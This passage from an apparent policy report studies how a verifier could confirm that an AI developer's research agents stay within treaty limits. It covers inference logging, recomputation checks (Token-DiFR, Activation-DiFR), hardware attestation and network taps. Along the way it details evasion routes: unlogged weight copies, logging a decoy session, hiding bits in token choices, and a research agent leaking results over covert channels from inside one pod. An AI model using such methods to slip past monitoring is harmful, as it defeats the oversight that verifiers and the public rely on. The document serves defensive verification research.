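Scher supports his claim that inference needs relatively few chips by citing DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. DeepSeek published an overview of its inference system on 1 March 2025, according to Huanqiu's Chinese news report *DeepSeek知乎披露开源周数据 理论利润率达545%*. Each node, a server with eight H800s (a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market), generated 14,800 output tokens per second. This figure appears in *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) by LMSYS, the organisation behind the open-source inference engine SGLang.

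A thousand agents that each produce 50 tokens a second produce 50,000 between them, and

50,000 / 14,800 ≈ 3.4.

At that rate, four nodes, or 32 GPUs, would be enough.

This leaves out prompt processing, which DeepSeek ran on separate nodes, but totals for a whole day include it. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that the system took in 608 billion tokens over 24 hours, 342 billion of them from the cache, and produced 168 billion. Huanqiu gives the cost as $87,072 a day at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, which implies 1,814 GPUs, or about 227 nodes. Each node therefore averaged roughly 8,600 output tokens a second with prompt processing included. At that rate, 1,000 agents need six nodes, or 48 GPUs, which would cost about $2,300 a day to rent.

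Even six nodes is probably too few. DeepSeek's users each received only 20 to 22 tokens a second. Inference engines reach high totals by answering many requests at once, which slows each request, so a node that had to give every agent 50 tokens a second would produce fewer tokens in total.

A small cluster is also less efficient than a large one. DeepSeek spread token generation across 18 nodes. When LMSYS reproduced the system with nine H100 nodes, each node generated 22,282 tokens a second on shorter prompts, 5.2 times as many as when each pair of nodes ran its own copy of the model. At the paired rate of about 4,300 tokens a second per node, 1,000 agents would need 12 nodes.

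Agents' prompts are also longer than most chat prompts. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures the effect by replaying recorded coding-agent sessions of up to 200 turns, with an average prompt of about 27,000 tokens. The benchmark adds simulated agents until the system becomes too slow. NVIDIA reports that with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer model, its GB300 supports 57.5 agents per GPU and its older H200 supports 1.4. At those rates, a thousand agents would need 18 GB300s or 715 H200s (about 90 nodes).

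These results are for slower agents than the estimate assumes. NVIDIA gives the required speed as 30 tokens a second, while Artificial Analysis lists 20 for its slowest tier. The H200 figure may also be too pessimistic, because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 set-up itself, while Artificial Analysis put together the H200 one.

A rule that classified chips by arithmetic speed alone would underestimate how many agents some of them can run, because token generation depends heavily on memory. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules, has 15 percent of the H800's speed at low-precision arithmetic. Yet an H20 node generated 5,700 tokens a second in LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), or 39 percent of DeepSeek's rate on an H800 node. The comparison is rough because the two set-ups differ.

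| Measurement | What it covers | Hardware for 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's generation nodes | Output only | 4 nodes (32 H800s) |
| DeepSeek's whole service | Output and users' prompts | 6 nodes (48 H800s) |
| LMSYS, H20 nodes | Output only | 9 nodes (72 H20s) |
| LMSYS, H100 nodes in pairs | Output only | 12 nodes (96 H100s) |
| AA-AgentPerf, GB300 | Recorded agent sessions, newer model, slower output | 18 GB300s |
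| AA-AgentPerf, H200 | Recorded agent sessions, newer model, slower output | 90 nodes (715 H200s) |

The numbers also go out of date quickly. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports that a single GB200 GPU generated 13,386 tokens a second, nearly as many as one of DeepSeek's eight-GPU nodes. Software can matter as much as hardware. Between April and June 2026, engineers increased the throughput of DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300s about fivefold at the same speed per user, according to PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang*. NVIDIA claims that its newer Vera Rubin system has up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt, though the benchmark's owner has yet to review that result. If an agreement exempted clusters below a fixed number of chips, an exempt cluster could run more agents every year.

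On a declared cluster of 100,000 accelerators, 48 GPUs are about one in 2,000, and even 715 are less than 1 percent. A verifier who compared the cluster's total work with its logged tokens would need very precise measurements to notice either. Both numbers are well below the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues set out to monitor. Power consumption would not reveal a small fleet on new chips either. At NVIDIA's figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt, the GPUs for 1,000 agents draw about 16 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building could supply.

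The experiments are easier to find than the agents because they can occupy far more GPUs. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the benchmark's simulated agents wait about a second for a typical tool call, but a research agent may wait minutes or hours for a training run. In the invented autoresearch records, the agent wrote 830 tokens in just under six minutes, or about 2.4 a second. A thousand agents like it would together generate a sixth of the tokens that one DeepSeek node could. Each would need at least one GPU for its five-minute training runs, so the experiments would occupy at least 1,000 GPUs and the inference only a handful. The ratio would be different for agents that mostly read, reason and write code.

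### What would close the gaps, and what it would cost

The simplest remedy is an inventory of every copy of the weights, with its hash, location and purpose. Inspectors could pick a server and check which inventory entry covers the model running on it. The inventory would show where ordinary test servers and evaluation jobs are, but not what anyone used them for. Someone using a second copy to bypass the gateway would leave it off the list, so inspectors would also have to search for unlisted copies.

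Hashes are of limited use in that search because engineers often store weights at lower precision to save memory, which changes the files. Artificial Analysis, for example, has tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in two different 4-bit formats, whose files would have different hashes even though they hold essentially the same model. An inventory also has to cover the many checkpoints that reinforcement learning produces. Software could register each one automatically with little disruption to researchers, who would find it intolerable to fill in a form every time.

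Scher considers a stricter version in which chips would run only models on an approved list. This could also cover openly available models, at least on monitored chips. But the chips would have to prove which model they were running, and he expects proprietary hardware and software to make that difficult. He says the closest precedent is digital rights management, the copy protection used for media and software, which has a poor track record.

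Inspectors could check the inventory against logs of who reads the weights. An engine has to load the weights before it can answer requests, so the storage system can record which machine read which files, when, and under whose account. If 40 servers read a model's weights in a week and only 38 produced gateway records, someone has to explain the other two. This would turn up forgotten test servers and some second copies, with almost no burden on researchers.

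A server can pass the weights to another server from its own memory or disk, much as the training program does in reinforcement learning, and the storage system's logs would not record the transfer. Administrators could also edit these logs, unless the developer sends the verifier commitments to the logs' contents, as it would for gateway records.

Separating research clusters from weight storage would block more of the ways around the gateway. Machines on the research cluster would have no route to the weight files, so researchers and their agents could use the company's main models only through the gateway. Test servers could no longer run those models, and only the few people with access to weight storage could make a second copy of the weights.

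A limit on outgoing data would also make it harder to move the weights to undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart propose such limits for a different purpose, to keep groups of chips from joining a large distributed training run while leaving the small amount of bandwidth that text needs. A model with 700 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 700 gigabytes and would take eight days to send over a link limited to one megabyte per second.

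Separation hinders research far more than the other remedies do. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and studies of a model's internal workings all need the weights themselves. The developer would have to move this work to a controlled cluster that records every job, and a researcher who can now test an idea in an afternoon might wait days for access. The separation also can't be complete, because the training clusters produce new weights.

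The most direct remedy for ordinary unlogged inference is to require every engine to write the same record, wherever it runs. The verifier would then have an entry for each call, even if evaluation jobs, data generation and test servers kept bypassing the gateway. For reinforcement learning, it might be enough to log one entry per batch with the training step, the token count and a commitment to the saved text.

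Making sure the recording code stays in the engine is harder. Many of Artificial Analysis's set-ups use development builds or patched versions, and several turn off the engine's own log of incoming requests. Artificial Analysis reports that configurations for DeepSeek V4 Pro improved almost daily after the model's release. If a verifier had to approve every new build, a developer who waited two months for approval could have missed most of that spring's fivefold gain. Putting the recording code in a small separate component would let engineers change the rest freely. A cheater could still run an engine without that component, unless the developer encrypted the weights and released the keys only to servers that proved what software they were running.

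None of these measures covers an openly available model run on undeclared chips. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects. Calls to another company's API are easier to control, at least on the developer's own network, where the developer can send all outside model calls through its gateway and block other routes. This would somewhat inconvenience researchers who want to try a competitor's new model.

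A verifier that can't get all of these measures should probably ask first for weight-access logs and a common engine record. They would disrupt research much less than separation would, and a cheater would have to falsify records consistently in two systems, which might have different administrators.

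## Experiments on checking that a record matches the model that ran

A developer that logs every call can still falsify some of the records, by naming a different model from the one that answered or by replacing a completion with a harmless one. A simple check is recomputation, which means running a recorded call again on a trusted copy of the model and comparing the outputs. The outputs often differ even when the record is honest, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the record is false.

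### Why the same call can give different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the engine picks each token partly at random. Engineers can easily control this part by reusing the seed, the number from which a formula generates the random numbers. The same seed always gives the same sequence. They can also set the temperature to zero, which makes the engine always take the most probable token (greedy decoding).

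The rest comes from rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

An inference engine does an enormous number of such sums for each token, in whatever order is fastest. That order depends on how many other requests are in the same batch, which depends on how busy the server is. It also varies with the type of GPU and the software version. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, and the other requests in the batch can affect which ones. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can decide which one the model picks, and that changes the context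 for everything it writes afterwards.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt through Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different completions.

He and his colleagues also showed how to remove much of this variation. They wrote "batch-invariant" versions of the engine's arithmetic routines, which add numbers in the same order however many requests share the batch. If the model, software and chip also stay the same, the results are identical, and a verifier can check for an exact match. The engine runs somewhat more slowly, since it can no longer choose the fastest order for its current load. A developer with several types of GPU and an engine that changes every week would also struggle to keep everything else fixed. Karvonen and colleagues therefore expect that verifiers will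 still need statistical tests that tolerate the variation that occurs even when the record is accurate.

The noise affects few tokens. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, requested 1,000 completions of one prompt from OpenAI's 4o-mini with the same seed and arranged them as a tree that branches wherever two completions differ. About 95 percent of the points in the tree had only one continuation. When they repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B on their own server, the figure was 99.8 percent.

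### How Token-DiFR scores a completion

Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, checks a recorded completion without generating any text. The verifier runs the recorded prompt and completion through the model in a single pass and gets the model's prediction at every position, given the recorded text before it. One unexpected token therefore has little effect on the comparison at later positions, whereas a regenerated completion would diverge from the record at the first near-tie between candidate tokens.

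The method works as follows:

1. The engine uses a known seed for the call, and the log includes it.
2. At each position, the engine computes a raw score ℓᵢ, called a logit, for every possible token i. It adds random noise gᵢ, generated from the seed and multiplied by the temperature T, and outputs the token with the highest total, zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ. Many engines, including vLLM, already choose tokens this way. The noise follows a distribution (the Gumbel distribution) that makes each token win exactly as often as its probability requires.
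3. The verifier generates the same noise from the same seed, recomputes the logits, and finds its own winner.
4. The divergence score is the verifier's total for its own winner minus its total for the recorded token. If they are the same token, the score is zero.
5. The verifier lowers any extreme score to a fixed maximum, averages all the scores over many tokens, and compares the result with the averages from runs it knows to be honest.

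Suppose an agent's completion contains the word "halve", and the verifier's totals are 4.50 for "double" and 4.49 for "halve". The score is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the record instead contained "remove", with a total of 1.20, the score would be 3.30, and rounding would be a poor explanation.

The seed makes the test hard to evade. Without it, a verifier can only check whether the text is typical of the model, for instance by measuring how unlikely the tokens are, on average, under that model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated this simpler test by running a degraded model at a slightly lower temperature, which brought the average back to normal. Token-DiFR still detected the degraded model because the individual tokens no longer matched the noise generated from the seed.

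### What the tests caught

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B (a mixture-of-experts model), generating up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts. Their honest runs used two types of GPU, different ways of dividing the model between GPUs, and two inference engines. They then introduced one fault at a time: quantising the model (storing it at lower precision), quantising only the key-value cache, using a wrong seed, setting the temperature to 1.1 instead of 1.0, or adding a bug that replaced 1 percent of tokens with a random choice among the few most likely tokens.

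The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. Each score measures how well a method separates faulty batches from honest ones, counting only thresholds at which less than 1 percent of honest batches raise an alarm. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The last column is for Activation-DiFR, a variant that compares the model's internal values.

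| Fault | Token-DiFR, 300 tokens | Token-DiFR, 1,000 tokens | Token-DiFR, 10,000 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.506 |
| Weights in 4 bits | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Key-value cache in 8 bits | 0.587 | 0.718 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.507 |

Token-DiFR needs many tokens because much of any text is predictable, so most tokens match even when something is wrong. The 4-bit version of this model chose the same token as the verifier 93 percent of the time, and runs with the wrong seed did so 85 percent of the time.

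The temperature change went undetected because its effect was smaller than the variation between honest runs on different hardware. When the verifier used the same GPU type, layout and engine as the original run, Token-DiFR detected even this fault within a few thousand tokens. A verifier would therefore benefit from owning the same chips as the developer.

Someone also has to decide which inference setups count as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the Hugging Face engine differed from vLLM about as much as the 8-bit cache did, although it was supposedly running the same model at full precision. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the main honest baseline for that model. The two sides of a treaty would have to agree on such exclusions beforehand, or a developer could blame its engine for every failed check.

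A cloud provider might introduce most of these faults to cut costs. A verifier of research restrictions can probably tolerate a quantised cache, but it needs to know if the developer substituted another model or rewrote a completion. The main tests covered neither case. A different model should be easier to detect than a 4-bit copy of the right one. A rewritten completion would not match the recorded seed, and Token-DiFR can detect a seed mismatch in about a hundred tokens.

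A small edit is harder to find because honest runs also contain tokens that the verifier's copy of the model would have ruled out. These were about 4 in 10,000 tokens in honest Llama runs and about 12 in 10,000 in some honest Qwen3-30B-A3B runs, or an average of 0.2 to 0.6 per 500-token completion. One such token is therefore weak evidence of tampering. A developer that changed a single incriminating word might go undetected, although the words that followed might fit the replacement badly.

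The number of tokens also limits what a verifier can conclude about a single record. Karvonen and colleagues recommend batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens for Token-DiFR and note that each batch passes or fails as a whole. The two completions in the invented autoresearch records had 620 and 210 tokens, so a batch would span about 12 to 24 calls of similar length. Batches that size can detect a developer that always serves the wrong model, but they don't give a verdict on each sampled record, which the earlier sampling arithmetic assumed.

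### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

Activation-DiFR gets more evidence from each token by comparing activations, the intermediate values inside the model. These differ slightly between a faulty and a correct run even when both choose the same token. A large model has thousands of activations per token at each layer, too many to log, so the engine multiplies them by a random matrix it shares with the verifier and logs the handful of numbers that result. The verifier compresses its own activations the same way and measures the distance between the two results. Random projections of this kind approximately preserve distances, so a large difference between the activations remains visible after compression.

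This variant detected 4-bit weights from two to four tokens, so it can check a single short completion. When the original GPU and the verifier's were the same type, less than half a byte per token was enough to detect the 8-bit cache almost perfectly. When one was an A100 and the other an H200, detection with Qwen3-30B-A3B took 30 bytes per token to reach the same accuracy.

However, the fingerprints show only that the model processed the text, not that the model generated it. A developer could type a harmless completion by hand, run it through the correct model, and log valid fingerprints. This is why Activation-DiFR missed the wrong seed in the table. For a verifier worried about false text, Activation-DiFR can supplement Token-DiFR but can't replace it.

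TOPLOC, an earlier fingerprinting method, has the same weakness. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *VeriLLM* that it stores the 128 largest activations of the final layer once every 32 tokens, using 258 bytes each time. Karvonen and colleagues report that its single threshold for all models fails to detect quantisation, and that Activation-DiFR needs 25 to 75 percent less data than TOPLOC to reach the same accuracy.

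VeriLLM is a protocol for networks in which strangers rent out their GPUs. Each worker commits to its activations with a Merkle root, other workers recompute them, and a random draw decides which values everyone must reveal. The draw also exposes checkers who approved the result without doing the work. There is less evidence for VeriLLM than for DiFR, as Wang and colleagues report results for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, compared across an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090. Of 3,584 activations, 1,240 matched exactly and nearly all the rest were close. With a quantised version of the model, only 29 matched exactly.

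### Checking a company's own logs

The design by Rinberg and colleagues is the closest of these to a gateway log that someone checks, though it addresses a different problem, the theft of model weights. An attacker who has taken over an inference server could send the weights out hidden in ordinary answers, by altering the choice of words so that an accomplice can recover the weights from the text.

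In the proposed defence, the server that handles outside requests logs every input and output, along with the exact model release, the code version and the seed. A separate verification server re-runs a random subset on trusted copies of the model and code, and the security team investigates large discrepancies. The verification server can be slow and simple, and the company can isolate it as strictly as it likes, even cutting it off from the network entirely. Engineers can still optimise the main service.

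Rinberg and colleagues then calculated how much information an attacker could still smuggle out without failing the check. At each position, they counted the tokens that the verifier would accept as noise from an honest run. An attacker can send nothing where only one token is acceptable, but can send one bit by choosing between two. Adding up the bits across all positions gives an upper limit on what any hiding scheme could send.

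Their scoring method gave about 0.1 percent of honest Qwen3-30B-A3B tokens the worst possible score, so they also checked each token's rank before the noise was added. In their main results, a badly scoring token counted as only suspicious if it ranked among the model's top eight, and as dangerous if it ranked lower. An attacker limited to eight choices can send at most three bits per token, compared with about 16 if any token is allowed.

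The experiments ran four open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, checking limited an attacker to less than 0.5 percent of the data they could otherwise send. Stealing one terabyte of weights would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The paper gives two different false-positive rates, below 1 percent in the abstract and 0.01 percent in the introduction. The rate applies to each token, so 500-token answers would average five false alarms each at 1 percent, or one in every 20 answers at 0.01 percent. At either rate, a security team would have to look for patterns across many answers.

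For research restrictions, the same limit applies to messages hidden in records that pass the check. At 0.5 percent of 16 bits per token, a 500-token completion could carry about five letters. But the limit covers only tampering with the choice of tokens. A research agent that describes a prohibited experiment in innocent language is using the model normally, so its records would pass.

### What recomputation costs

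Recomputing a completion is faster than generating it because the verifier has the whole text and can process it in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput advantage at three to five times, and Rinberg and colleagues at three to ten. Wang and colleagues claim that the overhead of verification is about 1 percent of inference, but their latency figures show 33 milliseconds of recomputation for 1,278 milliseconds of inference, or 2.6 percent. The percentage may be higher on a busy service, where engines use the hardware more efficiently by generating text for many users at once.

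Research agents complicate these estimates because their prompts are long and mostly cached. In the second autoresearch record, the engine processed only 680 new prompt tokens and generated 210. A verifier who recomputed only that call would have to process all 22,290 tokens of its prompt and completion. If generating a token costs three to five times as much as processing one, the check would cost 13 to 17 times as much as the original call.

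Checking a whole session at once takes much less compute than checking each call separately. The last prompt of a session normally contains all the earlier completions, so one pass over it can check nearly every call. In the earlier example of a 100-step session, the verifier would process about 110,000 tokens instead of 5.95 million. This works only if the scaffold kept the full history in the prompt, including the model's reasoning.

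Checking a sample would still cost little. A sample of 3,000 separate agent calls at 27,000 tokens each, the average prompt length in Artificial Analysis' benchmark, comes to 81 million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, so checking the sample would cost a few hundred dollars at that price. A frontier model might cost more, but probably not enough to matter to a government.

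The accuracy is less certain at this scale. Rinberg and colleagues found only slight deterioration with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens, but that is less than half the benchmark's average. The largest model in either set of DiFR tests had 30 billion parameters.

### What the gateway has to record

Ordinary gateway logs are not detailed enough for these checks. The verifier needs the exact tokens the engine received, including text the user never sees, such as the template, the standard text that a service wraps around each prompt. A log that omitted the template would make accurate records look false. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR to check five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's results were close to those of the full-precision model, but three other companies' results diverged more than expected. At least two of the three were using an older template, which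 probably explains much of the difference.

The record also has to include every output token, the hash of the checkpoint and any adapters, the numerical precision, the engine version, the sampling settings and the seed. OpenTelemetry's spans and LiteLLM's log database don't record the checkpoint or, by default, the text. If a request has no seed, the gateway has to assign one. It should also stop callers from choosing their own, because Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker who can try many seeds can pick one that produces a hidden message.

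Many services also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. The engine has to log how it arrived at each token, and the verifier needs a copy of the small model too. Both papers outline how verification might work in this case, but neither tests it.

Token-DiFR without speculative decoding requires almost nothing extra from the engine, because vLLM already accepts a seed for each request. The main overhead is storing the text. Activation fingerprints require changes to the engine and, at 30 bytes per token, would take several times as much space as the text.

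### What a matching record leaves open

If a record passes, the verifier has good evidence that the named model would produce this completion from this prompt, but learns nothing about calls missing from the log. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the log contains every message and acknowledge that an attacker who could send unlogged answers would escape detection. Assuming a complete log is reasonable when a company is defending itself against an intruder, but much less so when the company running the log is the suspect.

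A developer could even hide a restricted session by running a permitted one on the same model and logging only the permitted one, with its real seed. Every logged token would pass the check because the model really generated it. But the developer would have to run both sessions, so its chips would do more work than the logged sessions required.

The verifier also needs a trusted copy of the weights, or access to a machine that holds one. If the developer supplies the wrong weights along with records made from them, the records will still match the weights. Committing to checkpoint hashes in advance prevents the developer from choosing the weights after it learns which records the verifier wants.

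Zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that let a verifier check a computation without repeating it, could in principle remove the need to share the weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, a proof for one 500-token completion would take about 15 days. For now, a verifier has to recompute the completion, so the developer has to let its weights, its most valuable asset, run on a machine that the verifier trusts.

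## Tying gateway records to the hardware that served the calls

To find work that nobody logged, a verifier needs evidence about the machines: what software they loaded, what passed over their cables, how much arithmetic they could have done, and how much electricity they drew. This evidence can't replace the log, because a verifier can only notice unexplained work on a chip if the developer has declared what the chip was doing.

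### Servers that sign what they loaded

With attestation, the hardware signs a statement about the software or model it is running. Attestation depends on a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the current version. At launch, the hardware measures the software it loads and signs the result with a key that anyone can trace to the manufacturer. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode extends the sealed area to the GPU, which signs its own report and encrypts its traffic to and from the CPU and other GPUs. A remote party checks both reports, and the GPU releases the session keys only if both reports are valid.

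The launch measurement covers the server's software but not the model's weights, which the server loads later. *Attestable Audit* (2026) deals with this by using an open-source inference server. The verifier reads the server's code and uses the launch measurement to confirm that this code is running. The server then hashes the weights it has loaded and includes the hash in the signed evidence. The verifier can trust the hash because it trusts the code that computed it. This would provide the checkpoint hash that ordinary gateway records lack, without relying on the developer's word. The necessary GPUs are already common, since Nvidia's Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Rubin generations all support trusted execution.

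To link attestation to the log, each server could generate a signing key in its sealed memory and include the matching public key in its attestation. It would sign every gateway record, adding its identity and a counter that rises by one with each call. A verifier could then trace any record to a particular server and checkpoint, and detect a deleted record from a gap in the numbering.

The developer could also keep the weights encrypted and have a key server release the decryption key only to machines that attest that they run approved software. An engine without the recording code would then never receive usable weights, so an employee or an agent couldn't secretly run the model on one. This would do less to restrain the developer, which trained the model and so had the weights unencrypted at some point. Restraining the developer as well would require training on attested machines and giving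 someone outside the company shared control of the key server.

Confidential mode slows some work down. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites one study that traced much of the overhead to data transfer between CPU and GPU, and another in which ordinary servers swapped models faster and had higher throughput. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, reports nearly normal speed under the right conditions. It also notes that the H100's protection depends on a trusted CPU from Intel or AMD, so a verifier has to trust two manufacturers. Most of the evidence concerns keeping inference confidential rather than the integrity of tool calls.

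Attestation also provides no information about a machine that isn't using it. A developer could restart a server in ordinary mode, run research agents on it overnight with an unencrypted copy of the weights, and switch back in the morning. To the verifier, the server would just appear to have been off.

An auditor who trusts the chip manufacturers might accept these limits, but a rival state probably wouldn't. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya considers it unlikely that states would trust commercial vendors to withstand foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own. Inspecting the chips wouldn't be enough to establish trust. He cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only its dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. The change was nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control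 researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and, according to Cankaya, have failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips.

### Fingerprinting the traffic at the edge of a pod

Cankaya, who like Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system in which the two sides never have to trust the same chip. His 2026 working paper describes how to add it to existing data centres, in principle using off-the-shelf components. The paper is a draft, published to attract corrections, and nobody has built the complete system.

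The design divides an inference cluster into pods of perhaps a few hundred accelerators. All traffic into or out of a pod must pass through a network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the traffic on a cable without depending on the computers at either end. The heaviest traffic, in which chips exchange parts of a calculation, stays inside the pod, so the taps only have to keep up with prompts, completions, files and administrative messages.

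One call from a research agent would go through the system as follows:

1. The agent's request enters the pod over a tapped cable, an engine answers it, and the completion leaves the same way. The tap receives these bytes mixed with everything else on the cable.
2. The tap computes a hash for each group of packets. It has no information about where one request ends and another begins.
3. The hashes leave on an optical fibre that splits in two, so the developer and the verifier receive the same signal. The developer recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
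4. The developer keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, which lists the hashes that belong to each request.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The developer sends the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the technical details of each calculation to a sealed room inside the data centre.
6. The room holds separate computers trusted by the developer, the verifier and a third party. Each set of computers checks the traffic against the hashes and the manifest, recomputes the completion, and screens it for prohibited uses.
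7. If the computers agree, the room releases a short result to both sides. When nothing is wrong, this might be no more than a list of the hashes checked.

The splitter in the third step can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope. In Cankaya's design, the only parts that both sides must trust are components like this, which contain no logic to tamper with.

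If the developer can't produce traffic that matches a chosen hash, it fails the check. If the recomputed completion differs from the recorded one, the developer may have lied about the calculation or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the two sides investigate. If the computers in the room produce different results, nothing leaves the room and the discrepancy is investigated. Cankaya expects the recomputation to match exactly, without DiFR's statistical allowance. For this, the developer would have to record the chip model, how it divided the AI model between chips, and how many requests shared each batch, in addition to what DiFR needs. Of these additions, only the batch size changes from moment to moment.

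The manifest serves the same purpose as a gateway log because it identifies the requests in the hashed traffic. Each hash covers an arbitrary slice, which might contain the end of one completion, part of a file download and the start of another completion. Without a manifest, the verifier could only demand long stretches of traffic and hope that they contained whole requests. The manifest's private version can include the tokens and a compressed copy of the model's internal values. The developer can also give the verifier a public version with labels such as "prompt completion" or "file download". A gateway already records much of this information, so a developer could build a large part of the manifest by adding hash numbers to its gateway records.

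The taps greatly improve coverage because they also hash calls that the gateway never received. Sampling these hashes can therefore reveal unlogged inference, which sampling the log cannot do. If an engineer calls a test server directly, the completion still crosses a tap on its way out of the pod. The developer must then either leave the hash without a manifest entry or invent an entry that will survive recomputation.

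This depends on the developer being able to explain nearly everything that leaves a pod, and Cankaya asks readers whether that is feasible. Much of the traffic at a GPU server has nothing to do with inference. Remote-login sessions and temperature readings, for example, can't be recomputed from a model and a prompt. Cankaya lists the traffic's actual composition as an open research question. Allowing more unexplained traffic leaves more room for unlogged completions.

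An agent could also run its scaffold, model and experiments all inside one pod. No calls would then cross a tap, and the agent would need to send out only a result, perhaps by radio signal or over the power line. Cankaya thinks keeping such hidden channels below a few kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. That limit would prevent the theft of a large model, but a useful research finding can be short enough to get through.

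### A tap for a whole data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for a tap on the connection between a data centre and the outside world. The tap, called a Secure Gateway Device, differs from an inference gateway in that it doesn't read requests or route them to models.

The device is meant to stop the developer from hiding messages in parts of the traffic that recomputation can't check. The sender can freely choose some of the numbers in packet headers, and can also encode a message in the gaps between packets. The device therefore replaces these numbers with random ones and releases packets on a fixed schedule. The developer and the verifier generate the random numbers jointly, as they could when choosing records to sample, so neither can use them to send a message. Optical splitters let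 both sides check that the device used the right numbers.

Hashing each packet separately would let the verifier guess the contents of short packets, as it could with unpadded log records. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a single chip built for hashing could guess any meaningful sequence shorter than seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or computing each hash over many packets.

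All the paper's performance figures are estimates, because nobody has built the hardware. A Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, but a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second. Other groups have built equipment that rewrites packets at that speed, though only for use by one party that trusts it.

The storage estimate is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes 100,000 Hopper GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens per second, with every token sent separately in about 200 bytes of formatting. The developer would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, and the verifier 200 petabytes of hashes. The developer's total is some 600 times the 2 petabytes estimated earlier for the text that a cluster this size would take in, mainly because of the formatting. The drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the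 cost of the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues expect that sending tokens in groups, compressing the data and hashing longer stretches would cut storage by several orders of magnitude.

Hidden messages in the model's output are a bigger problem. Using the results of Rinberg and colleagues, the paper estimates that a developer could hide about 0.1 bits in each token without failing a statistical check. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact recomputation would prevent most of this. The developer could also send signals by faking hardware failures and choosing the point at which an answer breaks off. At normal failure rates, this would carry only about one kilobit a day.

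A kilobit (125 bytes) is far too small to hold a model's weights or even a short training script, but it is enough to convey whether each of a thousand experiments succeeded. Cankaya and colleagues regard hidden work with a very small output as the main remaining risk, and say defending against it requires separate checks on how busy the chips are.

This tap's location is also a drawback for monitoring research agents. Cankaya and colleagues designed it for a service with outside customers, whose requests have to cross the edge of the data centre. A research agent's scaffold may run in the same building as the model, in which case none of its calls would pass through the tap. Taps around each pod would capture those calls, but the operator would have to install many more of them.

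### Comparing logged tokens with chip-hours

Chips have to spend time computing a hidden result even if it never leaves the building. A verifier could add up the tokens in the log, estimate how much arithmetic they required, and compare that with how much the chips could have done.

A model performs about two operations per active parameter to process each token, one multiplication and one addition. Active parameters are the weights used to process a given token, which in a mixture-of-experts model are only some of the total. The estimate leaves out the work of relating each token to the text before it, which becomes substantial when prompts are long.

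Let N be the number of chips, F the operations each can perform per second, u the fraction of that capacity in use, and A the number of active parameters. The chips then process

N · F · u / (2A)

tokens per second. Take 1,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, run at 30 percent of capacity, and serve a model with 100 billion active parameters:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 / (2 × 10¹¹) = 1.5 million tokens per second.

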